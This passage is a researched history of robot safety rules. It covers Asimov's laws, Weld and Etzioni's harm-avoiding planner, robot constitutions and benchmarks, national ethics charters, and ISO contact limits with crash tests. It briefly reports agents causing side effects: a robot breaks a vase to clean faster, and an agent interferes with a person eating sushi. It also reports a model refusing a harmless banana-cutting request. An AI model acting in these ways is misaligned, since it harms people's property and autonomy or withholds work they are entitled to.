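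Abiri's evidence on cost comes largely from environmental regulation. One research review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. However, environmental regulators were mostly dealing with pollution they could measure, so they had a much better chance of targeting a real harm than a committee writing rules for a machine that has not yet caused one. His argument is therefore more relevant to the cost of regulation than to its timing.

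Dobbe also supports stronger safety measures, but he expects them to take time. He observes that new technologies have often needed many decades to develop effective safety standards and practices, which often met resistance even after they were well established. He wants AI developers to borrow methods from system safety, which has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades, instead of inventing new ones that focus only on the model.

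The argument about a race with China applies less directly to robots, because a heavy robot arm can crush a person's hand regardless of which country leads in AI. While some politicians wanted to ban state rules, the robotics industry expanded its own American safety standard in 2025 and 2026.

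## Asimov's laws and the 1994 proposal to build them into software

Isaac Asimov's three laws are the best-known safety rules for robots, and some later ethics charters borrowed from them, but no standards body ever adopted them. Asimov worked them out in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first published them in the 1942 story "Runaround". In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
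2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked other researchers to write the First Law in a form that a program could follow, and showed how to do part of it. Their influence is easier to trace than Asimov's because they published an algorithm that later researchers could use or change.

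### A plot device

Asimov needed laws that would go wrong in interesting ways. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is ordered to collect fuel from a dangerous pool. It approaches to obey the order but retreats to protect itself, so it runs in circles at the distance where the two motives balance. A man ends the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which triggers the First Law. Asimov later said the laws' 61 words had "just enough ambiguity" to give him new stories.

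An engineering specification should ensure that two companies following it build machines that behave alike, and that an inspector can check them. Asimov's laws do not define harm, set an acceptable level of risk, or include a test for compliance.

Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article published in two parts in December 1993 and January 1994. Some of the problems he found come from language. A robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because the robot is much stronger than the person giving the order. A designer could also define "human" by skin colour or accent, and the robot could then harm anyone outside that definition without breaking the First Law.

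Other problems arise when a robot has to judge risks or doesn't know enough to foresee harm. Almost any action carries some risk to someone, so a robot has to decide how much risk the First Law allows. In one story, a robot knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. In another, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serves it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knew it was doing harm.

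Someone would also have to check that every robot contained the laws and that nobody had altered them. In one of Asimov's stories, officials remove the clause that forbids a robot to let a person come to harm by doing nothing. A robot without that clause could drop a weight above a person, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then let it fall.

Clarke tried adding the laws that the stories seemed to take for granted. One forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build a robot that is not subject to them. The longer set was harder to interpret, and he concluded that nobody can reliably control robots with a set of rules. That conclusion goes further than his evidence allows. Robots that misbehave make more interesting stories, so Asimov's fiction cannot show how often a rule would fail in a real machine. But the problems of vague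 words, uncertain risks and inspection do not depend on the stories.

Clarke also believed that the laws influenced roboticists, "if only subconsciously". His best evidence is Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot and traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager. The stories may well have drawn him into robotics, but his enthusiasm did not quickly lead to formal safety rules. American factories used industrial robots for 25 years before the country had a safety standard for them.

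### Rules for people instead of robots

In 2009 a roboticist at Texas A&M University and a systems engineer at Ohio State University objected that Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety. The law treats a robot as a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. Robots at that time also could not reliably recognise people, judge their intentions or follow open-ended conversation. The two researchers proposed three alternative laws:

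1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and still satisfy the first two laws.

Their first law requires researchers to follow existing rules, which some were not doing. In 1995, authorities in Kansas stopped a Carnegie Mellon University team driving an autonomous car across the country, because the team lacked some of the required permits. The two critics thought some research groups preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission.

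*Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) also puts the duty on people. It argues that nobody needs to teach robots the laws, because engineers can build protection into a machine, as they do with cars that brake for obstacles. It suggests a legal ban on robots that violate the First Law, like the ban on chemical weapons.

### Weld and Etzioni's four questions

Weld and Etzioni kept the duty on the machine but made it much narrower. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, begin with two agents that obey their orders and still do damage. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe, and asked four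 questions:

1. How can a programmer define harm formally?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without needing too much computation?
3. What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
4. When should it stop a person from harming herself?

Weld and Etzioni wanted an agent that accepts any plan that reaches its goal and respects a list of constraints. They could have defined harm by giving every state of the world a score, but an agent looking for the best score might have to examine every possible plan. Requiring the agent to prove that each action is harmless would also take too much computation.

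The 1994 proposal defined two kinds of constraint. A `dont-disturb` constraint protects a condition throughout the plan, such as the survival of files that have no backup. A `restore` constraint lets the agent break a condition while it works but requires the agent to restore it by the end. For example, an agent may uncompress a file to read it but must compress it again afterwards.

Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start, Wⱼ the state after action j, and Wₙ the state after the last action. Let C(x) be the protected condition for some object x, such as a file. A plan satisfies the two constraints under these conditions:

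- **`dont-disturb(C)`:** for every x, if C(x) is true in W₀, it is true in every Wⱼ from j = 1 to n.
- **`restore(C)`:** for every x, if C(x) is true in W₀, it is true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C(x) to be false.

Both definitions compare the world with its starting state, so the agent does not have to repair existing problems. If a user wants all of someone's files kept private and one is already public, the agent may leave it public but must not expose another. This also means `dont-disturb` constraints can never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

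The answer to the third question is a strict ranking. A `dont-disturb` constraint overrides a direct order, as the First Law overrides the Second, but an order overrides a `restore` constraint. An agent should therefore refuse to destroy valuable files, but it should still do a job that leaves one file uncompressed.

Weld and Etzioni only sketched an answer to the fourth question. A programmer could extend the constraints to cover other people's actions, so that the agent would clean up after them and try to stop them from doing damage. But they expected users to find this extremely annoying. The agent might tidy up while someone was still working, or neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers.

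### How the planner deals with a threat

The planner builds a plan by adding actions that help reach the goal. Before it adds one, it compares each of the action's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint. This check can find that no conflict is possible, that a conflict is certain, or that there will be a conflict under a particular condition. If a conflict is possible, the planner has four options:

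- **Disavow:** keep the action if its effect was already true at the start, because it does no new damage.
- **Confront:** if the harmful effect happens only in certain circumstances, make sure those circumstances do not hold when the action runs.
- **Evade:** add steps so that the condition that would create the conflict is false after the action.
- **Refuse:** drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

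For example, the softbot with the full disk has the constraint that every file must be on backup tape or still on the disk. One document, `paper.tex`, is on the disk but not on tape.

1. To free space, the planner considers deleting `paper.tex`. After that, the file would no longer exist on the disk.
2. The check finds that this breaks the constraint if `paper.tex` is not on tape.
3. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start. It cannot confront it either, because the delete command removes the file in all circumstances.
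4. It can evade the conflict by copying the file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise it must refuse to delete the file and find another way to free space.

| State of the world | On tape? | On disk? | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | No | Yes | Holds |
| After copying to tape | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| After copying and then deleting | Yes | No | Holds |
| After deleting without copying | No | No | Broken |

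Checking an action against a constraint takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of facts the action changes multiplied by the number of terms in the constraint. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to explore, which may save time, but the planner may also have to search much further for a safe plan, or may never stop.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds steps to satisfy the `restore` constraints by cleaning up. If it cannot clean up one thing, it moves on to the next. This can fail when the first stage picks an action that leaves a permanent mess, even though a cleaner action was available. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they studied, partly because people can reverse most actions on a computer or in a kitchen.

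### Where the method fails

The planner's guarantee holds only if the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, every action has predictable effects, and the programmer has listed every fact that each action changes. If another user erased the tape just after the softbot had copied `paper.tex` to it, the softbot would delete the last copy while following a plan that had passed its safety check. These assumptions routinely fail when a robot shares a bench with a person, because the person moves and the robot's sensor readings contain errors.

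The planner also protects only what someone has listed. If nobody writes a constraint about photographs, the planner may delete them. The person who writes the constraints, rather than the robot, therefore has to deal with Clarke's problem of vague words by deciding in advance what counts as harm.

The method handles trade-offs badly too. An agent making an omelette has to break some eggs, so a ban on breaking eggs is too strict, but the agent should not waste them. Weld and Etzioni considered telling the agent to use as little as possible, but finding the plan that used the least could mean examining every plan, which they had set out to avoid. They did not claim to have found the right definition of harm. They thought the most important open problem was how to relax the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that the world changes only when the agent acts.

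### Research on side effects after 1994

Pynadath and Tambe (2001) responded directly to the 1994 proposal in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*. They were working on software assistants that handled tasks such as rescheduling meetings for researchers. They kept the idea of explicit safety constraints by letting users set constraints that the assistants had to respect. But their assistants planned with probabilities instead of assuming that every action has a predictable result.

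The problem came up again with agents that learn from rewards. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They cited Weld and Etzioni among earlier calls for safety research and noted that the 1994 work was mainly about classical planning. Their own proposals were based on rewards, for example penalising an agent for changing its surroundings. The citation shows that they knew the earlier paper, but it is weaker evidence of influence than if they had built on its method.

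Researchers working on learning agents also had to decide which state to compare the current world with. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. They found that an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to undo or prevent changes made by others. In one simulation, such an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. Weld and Etzioni had also used the starting state, but their basic planner avoided this problem because they assumed that nobody else changed anything.

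Some later work therefore builds directly on the 1994 paper, but much of it reached the same problem by studying a different kind of machine, an agent trained on a single reward. Anyone who trains such an agent is likely to notice that it damages things the reward leaves out, whether or not they have read Weld and Etzioni.

Researchers have kept formalising the First Law in other ways. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) starts with an agent whose only preference is to keep another agent from harm, and extends this to all the people around it. This is closer to the scoring approach that Weld and Etzioni rejected as too demanding. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a robot that predicts when a person is walking towards danger and works out where it could intercept them. The robot ranks its options by Asimov's laws, partly by how far each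 keeps the person from danger. The researchers used the laws as a test case despite their "obvious shortcomings".

### Robot constitutions

Asimov's wording became usable once language models could control robots. In 2009, roboticists had dismissed the laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A developer can now put a set of English rules, called a constitution, before a model's instructions and ask the model whether an action breaks them. Ahn and colleagues wrote a constitution for robots by hand in 2024. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried generating constitutions from data because they thought handwritten rules would miss too many rare situations.

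*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) also introduces a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark. For one part, the researchers took ordinary photographs of homes and offices, used an image generator to add dangers such as a chainsaw, and used a language model to generate good and bad instructions for each scene. For another, they turned reports of real injuries from about 100 American hospitals into questions. A third part contains dilemmas like the one in "Runaround". The model being tested must classify instructions by whether they are undesirable, or by whether they violate a constitution, and the researchers compare its answers with human judgements. The validation set contains 2,273 instructions, of which people labelled 1,140.

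In another version, the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still follow its constitution. The table gives the share of answers that matched human judgement, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
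| Asimov's laws after ten automatic amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Asimov's laws improved the score by only 1.5 percentage points in the normal version. The gain in the reversed version was much larger, but it overstates the value of the laws because the model without a constitution was simply asked whether an instruction was undesirable, and had no fixed text to rely on when the researchers reversed its values. The amendments meant to handle awkward cases, such as a surgeon robot that must cut a patient to save her life, lowered the score of Asimov's laws but raised the scores of many other constitutions.

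The laws' effect also varied by model. On the injury questions, they lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. With a generated constitution of six rules, both scored higher, Gemini at 94.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 93.2%.

These scores measure judgements about text and images, not how safely a robot moves. Rules in English also still need interpretation, which can lead to the kind of mistake Clarke described. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

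Sermanet and colleagues took from Asimov their benchmark's name, part of its motivation and one set of rules. Their method comes from Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses written principles to criticise and revise answers. Weld and Etzioni's planner checked an action's listed effects against a logical condition and could guarantee a safe plan if its assumptions held. A model given a constitution can deal with situations nobody listed, but it can't guarantee safety in this way.

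Others have used the laws in similar ways. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) puts a four-law version into a language model's instructions, including the law Asimov added in 1985 to place humanity above any individual. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that the AgentSafe benchmark is based on the three laws. In AgentSafe's tests, many agents noticed a hazard but failed to plan around it.

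### Later ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's later benchmarks were closer to ordinary engineering. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos of developing dangers and questions about a particular robot's physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

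Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic on 30 July 2026. Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities* explains that it tests whether the model directing a robot refuses risky actions or asks a person for help when it should. It includes decisions about loads that are too heavy and objects that are out of reach, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), but not faults that occur at set moments or surroundings that change during a task. ASIMOV-2.0 includes video questions about when someone should intervene, but they do not measure how long a real robot takes to respond.

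Jindal and colleagues took their measure of adequate safety from two industrial standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, which grade how reliably a safety function must work. Asimov's laws have no such grades because his robots were supposed to be unable to break them.

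## Robot ethics charters and guidelines, 2004 to 2016

Between 2004 and 2016, governments, researchers and a standards body drew up rules for robots that would work in homes, hospitals and shops. Few such robots were on sale, so the drafters had to imagine most of the hazards. Their five best-known documents range from a survey of ethical questions to a published standard.

| Document | Published by | Legal force |
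|---|---|---|
| Roboethics Roadmap (2006) | European Robotics Research Network | None |
| Safety guidelines for next-generation robots (2007) | Japan's economy ministry | None, official advice |
| Robot Ethics Charter (2007 draft) | South Korea's commerce ministry | None, never adopted |
| Principles of Robotics (2010) | UK research councils | None |
| BS 8611 (2016) | British Standards Institution | None of its own, voluntary guidance |

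### A robot in every home

A South Korean government report forecast that every household would have a robot at some point between 2015 and 2020, according to The Future of Things' *South Korea Drafting Robotic Laws* (2007). Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer* gives 2013 as the official goal, while Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) gives 2020 for household robots and 2018 for a robot surgeon.

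Japanese officials had similar hopes. *ロボット政策研究会 報告書* (2006), published that May by the government's Robot Policy Study Group, repeated a forecast that the country's robot market would grow from 0.5 trillion yen to 6.2 trillion by 2025, more than half of it from robots for daily life. At the time, robots outside industry brought in about 7 billion yen a year, little more than 1% of the value of industrial robot shipments.

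These forecasts gave officials a reason to act early. The Japan Times' *Robots will have to comply with safety guidelines* (2006) reports growing calls for rules because a shrinking population might lead employers to use many robots for nursing, security and cleaning. Japan's existing workplace rules covered robots on production lines, where a fence could keep people away.

### The Roboethics Roadmap

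*A Tough Balancing Act*, a history of Korean AI policy (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), credits the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio with coining the word "roboethics" in 2002. A robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, produced a general World Robot Declaration in 2004. In 2006 Veruggio coordinated the Roboethics Roadmap for the European Robotics Research Network, which linked university and industrial laboratories.

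The Roadmap dealt with the ethics of people who design, make and use robots, and left aside whether a machine could have morals of its own. For each kind of robot, such as humanoids, home helpers, medical robots and weapons, it listed possible problems. These included loss of privacy, emotional dependence on a machine, military use of civilian research and unequal access to the benefits.

The Roadmap set no requirements for laboratories to follow, so any influence would have to show up in what people chose to discuss. In April 2007 the Korean ministry presented its plan for a charter at a roboethics workshop in Rome, so researchers and officials were at least in contact. There is no clear evidence that the Roadmap caused anyone to redesign a robot.

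### Japan's guidelines and the injury log

Japan had already tried a safety procedure at the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where exhibitors showed about 100 kinds of service robot. A committee reviewed each manufacturer's safety specification for the robots in practical use and some prototypes. It checked that the manufacturer had designed out or guarded against hazards as far as possible, and that staff could realistically watch for the rest. Manufacturers also took out insurance. The Expo ran for six months without a robot accident, and the study group recommended national guidelines the following year.

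Japan's economy ministry planned to require robots to have enough sensors to avoid running into people, soft and light materials in case they did, and an emergency stop button. It also considered an independent body to test robots. UPI's *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007) reports that the draft defined risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is. This is the usual definition in machine safety. The ministry issued the final guidelines in July 2007.

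The most unusual proposal was that every advanced robot should contain a log of the injuries it caused. The study group had separately asked for a centre to collect and analyse accident reports. Together, the logs and the centre could have become a national injury database. No such database existed in the early years of factory robots.

Whether the guidelines changed engineering is doubtful. Kabe, Tanaka and colleagues (2009), in *Consideration on safety for emerging technology*, describe how a Japanese non-profit group of safety engineers assessed seven service robots. Their procedure had four steps:

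1. The manufacturer assesses the risks and reduces them, following general international standards for machinery.
2. The assessors judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, given the robot's benefits and the cost of making it safer.
3. They identify the serious hazards that remain.
4. They ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced those hazards.

For the second step they used a formula from American negligence law. A manufacturer is not negligent for leaving out a precaution if its cost (B) is greater than the probability of an injury (P) multiplied by the loss the injury would cause (L). One hazard they identified was a child hugging a robot that weighed 50 to 90 kilograms and pulling it over. Some manufacturers tested collisions with a child-sized crash dummy.

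None of the four steps depends on the 2007 guidelines. Kabe and colleagues wrote that no worldwide safety guidelines for service robots existed yet. A manufacturer that assessed its risks in 2008 could equally have been following the ministry's guidelines or the older machinery standards. In September 2008 the government convened another study group on robots, and according to a Cabinet Office summary, manufacturers, service companies, researchers and users all still raised safety standards and rules as an issue.

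The 2007 guidelines influenced later rules. In 2016 Japan's agriculture ministry drafted safety guidelines for self-driving farm machines, *ロボット農機に関する安全性確保ガイドライン（案）*, and tried to keep them consistent with the 2007 document while allowing for open fields and users with varied skills.

The idea of a testing body also survived. By 2015, AIST, a national research institute, had set up a Robot Safety Center, which had certified seven robots. Four companies had begun selling their certified robots. Certification gives a manufacturer a stronger reason to change a design than advice does, though it is unclear from these figures whether any of the seven designs had to be changed.

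There is no clear sign that Japan built the injury database. In 2021 Mitsubishi Research Institute asked care homes about near misses to produce *介護ロボットの安全・安心な利用のための手引き*, a guide to using care robots safely. The guide reported that there were still few examples. It does not mention a national database, which would have been an obvious source of more, but this omission does not prove that nobody built one.

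Japanese institutions have continued to write safety guidelines and standards for robots. AMED's *Development of Safety Guideline of Robotic devices for Nursing care* (2025) reports on a project that began in 2021 because inexperienced developers found it hard to choose safety measures from a risk assessment of their own product. In November 2023 METI, the economy ministry, announced a standard for companies that operate service robots. The standard covers staff training and causes of accidents such as worn brakes. Japan's AI Safety Institute published *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, a guide to evaluating the safety of robots that use AI, in July 2026.

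### South Korea's charter

Reports differ on who drafted the Korean charter. The Future of Things describes a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. By May 2007 Reuters was reporting a group of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, led it.

Kim's group wanted the charter to keep people in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data that robots collect and make every robot identifiable and traceable. The charter would also protect robots from abuse. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) adds that it would include ethical standards for rebuilding and destroying them. Military robots were to have separate rules, so the charter would not cover the sentry robot with a machine gun that South Korea had unveiled the year before.

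Cheon Joon-suck, a student at Sogang University, told Reuters that the charter would slow the development of advanced robots by imposing restraints before anyone had made them. Kim Jae-jin, a fellow student, thought ethical rules would reassure people who knew robots mainly from dystopian films. Kim Dae-won said the charter was not meant to restrict robotics.

Manufacturers had the opposite worry. Min Young-gi, a manager at their association, did not oppose a charter but told reporters that "the robot industry requires practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". His complaint was better founded than Cheon's, because a non-binding declaration is unlikely to slow research.

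In *Minding The Machines* (Ottawa Citizen, 2007), the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr argued that people should decide whether robots ought to take on human roles before drafting guidelines for them. He was also puzzled by the ministry's plan to write guidelines for "the robots themselves" as well as for producers and users.

Parliament gave the charter a legal basis in the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008). The act defines the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use intelligent robots, which answers part of Kerr's objection. But Article 18 permits the government to adopt the charter and does not require it to. Most of the act is about promoting the industry, with provisions for investment companies and a robot theme park.

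The government never adopted the charter. The act was due to expire in 2018, and some scholars published a revised draft of the charter that year in the hope of reviving interest. Parliament extended the act to 2028, but Park and colleagues found that the charter was still a draft in 2024, with no formal plan to adopt it. Pohl (2015) wrote in *A Comparison of Websites by Robot Manufacturers in Germany and Japan* that Korea had "implemented" the charter, an easy mistake because the law contains an article on it.

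Park and colleagues suggest that the charter stalled because most Korean robots stayed in factories, where the public rarely encountered them. Even in 2022, service robots made up only about a quarter of the country's robot sales by value. Public attention also moved to AI after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Officials then worked on AI principles and eventually a general AI law, which parliament passed in December 2024.

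Article 18 is still in the October 2025 version of the robot act, according to the table of contents published by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025). While the general charter was still pending, lawmakers added articles on safety certification and compulsory insurance for robots that move around outdoors.

The charter was an unadopted draft, so it was not an early standard and gave researchers no final text to follow. No Korean project is known to have changed course because of it.

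### Weng, Chen and Sun's proposal

In 2009 Weng, Chen and Sun, three researchers in Taiwan, argued that robots in homes needed a kind of safety rule that factory robots did not. A factory robot repeats known movements in a closed space, so an engineer can list its hazards and put guards around them. A home robot with some autonomy has to adapt to rooms and people its designers have never seen. The three called this danger "open-texture risk", borrowing legal philosophers' term for words whose meaning is uncertain in unforeseen cases.

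In "Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society" (2009), Weng, Chen and Sun proposed "Safety Intelligence", a set of restrictions in the robot's control system whose only purpose is to keep its behaviour safe. They wanted a legal framework to support these restrictions. They doubted that Asimov's laws could be the basis for robot safety, because they did not think a robot could become a moral agent that reliably applied those laws.

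Their distinction identifies a real gap in ordinary machine standards, which work best when a designer can predict what the machine will do. But someone still has to write the restrictions before an unforeseen case arises, and Weng, Chen and Sun offered only a framework for doing so, without a tested program. BS 8611 later listed a similar hazard, a self-learning robot that goes beyond its intended task, but dealt with it by having the designer assess the risk.

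### Britain's principles and its standard

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together a group of roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists, who wrote five principles. In paraphrase:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
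3. Designers should make robots safe and secure, as they would any other product.
4. Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

British law already covered much of the principles' content, including manufacturers' duty to sell safe products and operators' duty to respect privacy. The fourth principle goes furthest beyond existing duties, since many designers of toys and companion robots try to make a machine seem alive. Academics debated the principles at workshops and in journals over the following years, but there is no clear evidence that the councils refused a grant or that a laboratory abandoned a design because of them.

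BS 8611 gave designers a procedure for identifying ethical hazards, judging how serious the risks are and reducing them, much as they would with physical hazards such as a sharp edge or a heavy arm. *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (Perlongo, 2016) lists deception, addiction to robots and self-learning systems that exceed their remit among the hazards. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics who had worked on the 2010 principles and helped to draft the standard, said it was the first published standard he knew of for the ethical design of robots.

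The British Standards Institution published a revised edition in 2023, so the standard did not stall as the Korean charter had. In 2020 Winfield and Katie Winkle applied the standard's method to an imaginary robot teddy bear, looking for hazards such as a child becoming too attached to the toy. Winfield also chaired the group behind a 2021 engineering standard on transparency in autonomous systems, a subject close to the fourth British principle. In these examples ideas passed from one document to the next, but Winfield was involved each time.

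### Hazards foreseen and harms reported

Some of the hazards in these documents have since led to harm. Japan's ministry was mainly worried about collisions. The parents of a toddler said that a security robot knocked him down and ran over his foot at a Californian shopping centre in July 2016, but the manufacturer said that the boy had run into the robot. Individual reports like this cannot show how common such accidents are.

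Another accident, in January 2015, was harder to foresee. A robot vacuum cleaner in Changwon, South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and firefighters had to free her. Soft materials would not have prevented this, because the danger came from the suction and brushes the robot needed to clean. The ministry's general instruction to assess risks covers this accident better than its specific list of remedies does.

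The Korean drafters were right to worry about data. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures taken inside homes by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner had leaked online. South Korea's own best-known case involved a chatbot rather than a robot. The company ScatterLab launched Lee Luda in December 2020. The chatbot attracted hundreds of thousands of users within a month, then made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal information. ScatterLab withdrew it, and the privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021 under the country's data protection law.

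## Contact limits for robots that work beside people

In June 2006, while officials in Tokyo and Seoul were drafting principles for home robots, ISO published a new edition of its safety standard for factory robots, ISO 10218-1. The standard set numerical limits that let people work within reach of a moving robot if it was slow enough or weak enough. Few factories had tried this, and no research group had yet reported hitting a crash-test dummy with a robot at a car-testing centre. German researchers did so in 2007. The 2006 limits are therefore the closest robotics has come to setting a number before measuring the hazard, and they are precise enough to compare with the later measurements.

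### Three limits joined by "or"

ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006) calls this way of working collaborative operation, and defines it as direct cooperation between a person and a specially designed robot in a defined workspace. According to Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- **Speed:** the tool, or the plate that holds it, moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second.
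- **Power:** the maximum dynamic power is no more than 80 watts.
- **Force:** the maximum static force is no more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram object.

These conditions allow very different amounts of force. Power is force multiplied by speed, so a robot that pushes with 80 watts at 0.25 metres per second exerts 320 newtons, more than twice the static limit. At 0.05 metres per second, the same power gives 1,600 newtons. A robot that meets only the speed condition has no limit on its force.

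The limits do not quite qualify as an early standard, because researchers had already taken some measurements. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) list a 1996 Japanese study of how much pain volunteers could tolerate, and two 2004 papers on robots hitting people at one to two metres per second. Both 2004 papers use a car-industry score for head injury that requires acceleration in multiples of gravity, but they calculate it with acceleration in metres per second squared. Because the score raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this mistake alone would make it about 300 times too high.

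Practical experience was also scarce. A standards committee usually writes down what experts already do well, but *Safety of Industrial Robots* (Fryman and Matthias, 2012) explains that in this case industry and researchers were developing the knowledge and the standard at the same time. Jeff Fryman of the Robotic Industries Association and Björn Matthias of the robot manufacturer ABB were involved in the standards work themselves. Six years after ISO published its limits, they still called the data on how the human body responds to such contact "very scant".

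### Where the numbers may have come from

In *The "DLR Crash Report"*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues wrote that the limits were "presumably not based on a biomechanical analysis of human tolerance data". Each limit resembles a number from an older rule or field of research, but the connections are guesses.

The most familiar limit is the speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, which ISO had already advised in 1992 for a robot controlled from a hand-held programming unit. According to A3's *News About Changes in Robot Standards*, the new edition kept this "slow speed" for programming and renamed it "reduced speed". Engineers had suggested it as slow enough for a programmer to notice a dangerous movement and react, although some experiments with volunteers pointed to 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second. Neither the engineers' reasoning nor the experiments dealt with how hard the robot hits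 someone who fails to move away.

ISO's power limit matches a Japanese one. Kawasaki Robotics' *e-News* (2013) explains that Japan's workplace safety ordinance required a fence around any industrial robot with an output above 80 watts. Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015) report in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* that the first ISO robot standard drew on a Japanese standard based on that ordinance, so the number could have reached ISO that way. But the Japanese limit applied to the motor's rated power, while ISO's applied to the robot's maximum dynamic power.

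The 150-newton force limit may be based partly on research on powered doors. In a project that ended in 1995, German accident insurers asked volunteers which door forces they found bearable and used the answers to propose limits for a European standard, according to *Operating forces of power operated doors* by DGUV, the insurers' national association. ISO's later document on collaborative robots lists the European door standard in its bibliography, but this does not show that the robot limit came from the door research.

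### Crash tests with four robots

Haddadin and his colleagues worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which had built a 14-kilogram robot arm to work directly with people. Each of its seven joints had a torque sensor, so the arm could detect a collision anywhere along its length. The manufacturer KUKA had based a product on it. The researchers therefore had an interest in looser limits, though they also published results showing how their own arm could injure someone.

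They took the arm to the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club, and drove it into a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes. They attached a one-kilogram striking piece with force and acceleration sensors, hit the dummy at five speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second, and recorded the dummy's measurements 20,000 times a second. They then tested three KUKA factory robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. All three struck a cheaper device that imitated the dummy's head, and the two heaviest later struck the dummy itself.

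The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which combines the strength of a blow with its duration. To calculate it, an engineer takes an interval during the impact, averages the head's acceleration over it in multiples of gravity, raises that average to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the interval's length. The HIC is the highest value for any interval. A score of 650 means a 5% chance of serious injury.

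At speeds up to 2 metres per second, eight times the ISO limit, all four robots scored in the best category of the European car-safety rating. Even when the 2,350-kilogram robot struck at 3.7 metres per second, the estimated chance of serious injury was 3.6%. The 235-kilogram robot scored almost the same as the 2,350-kilogram one.

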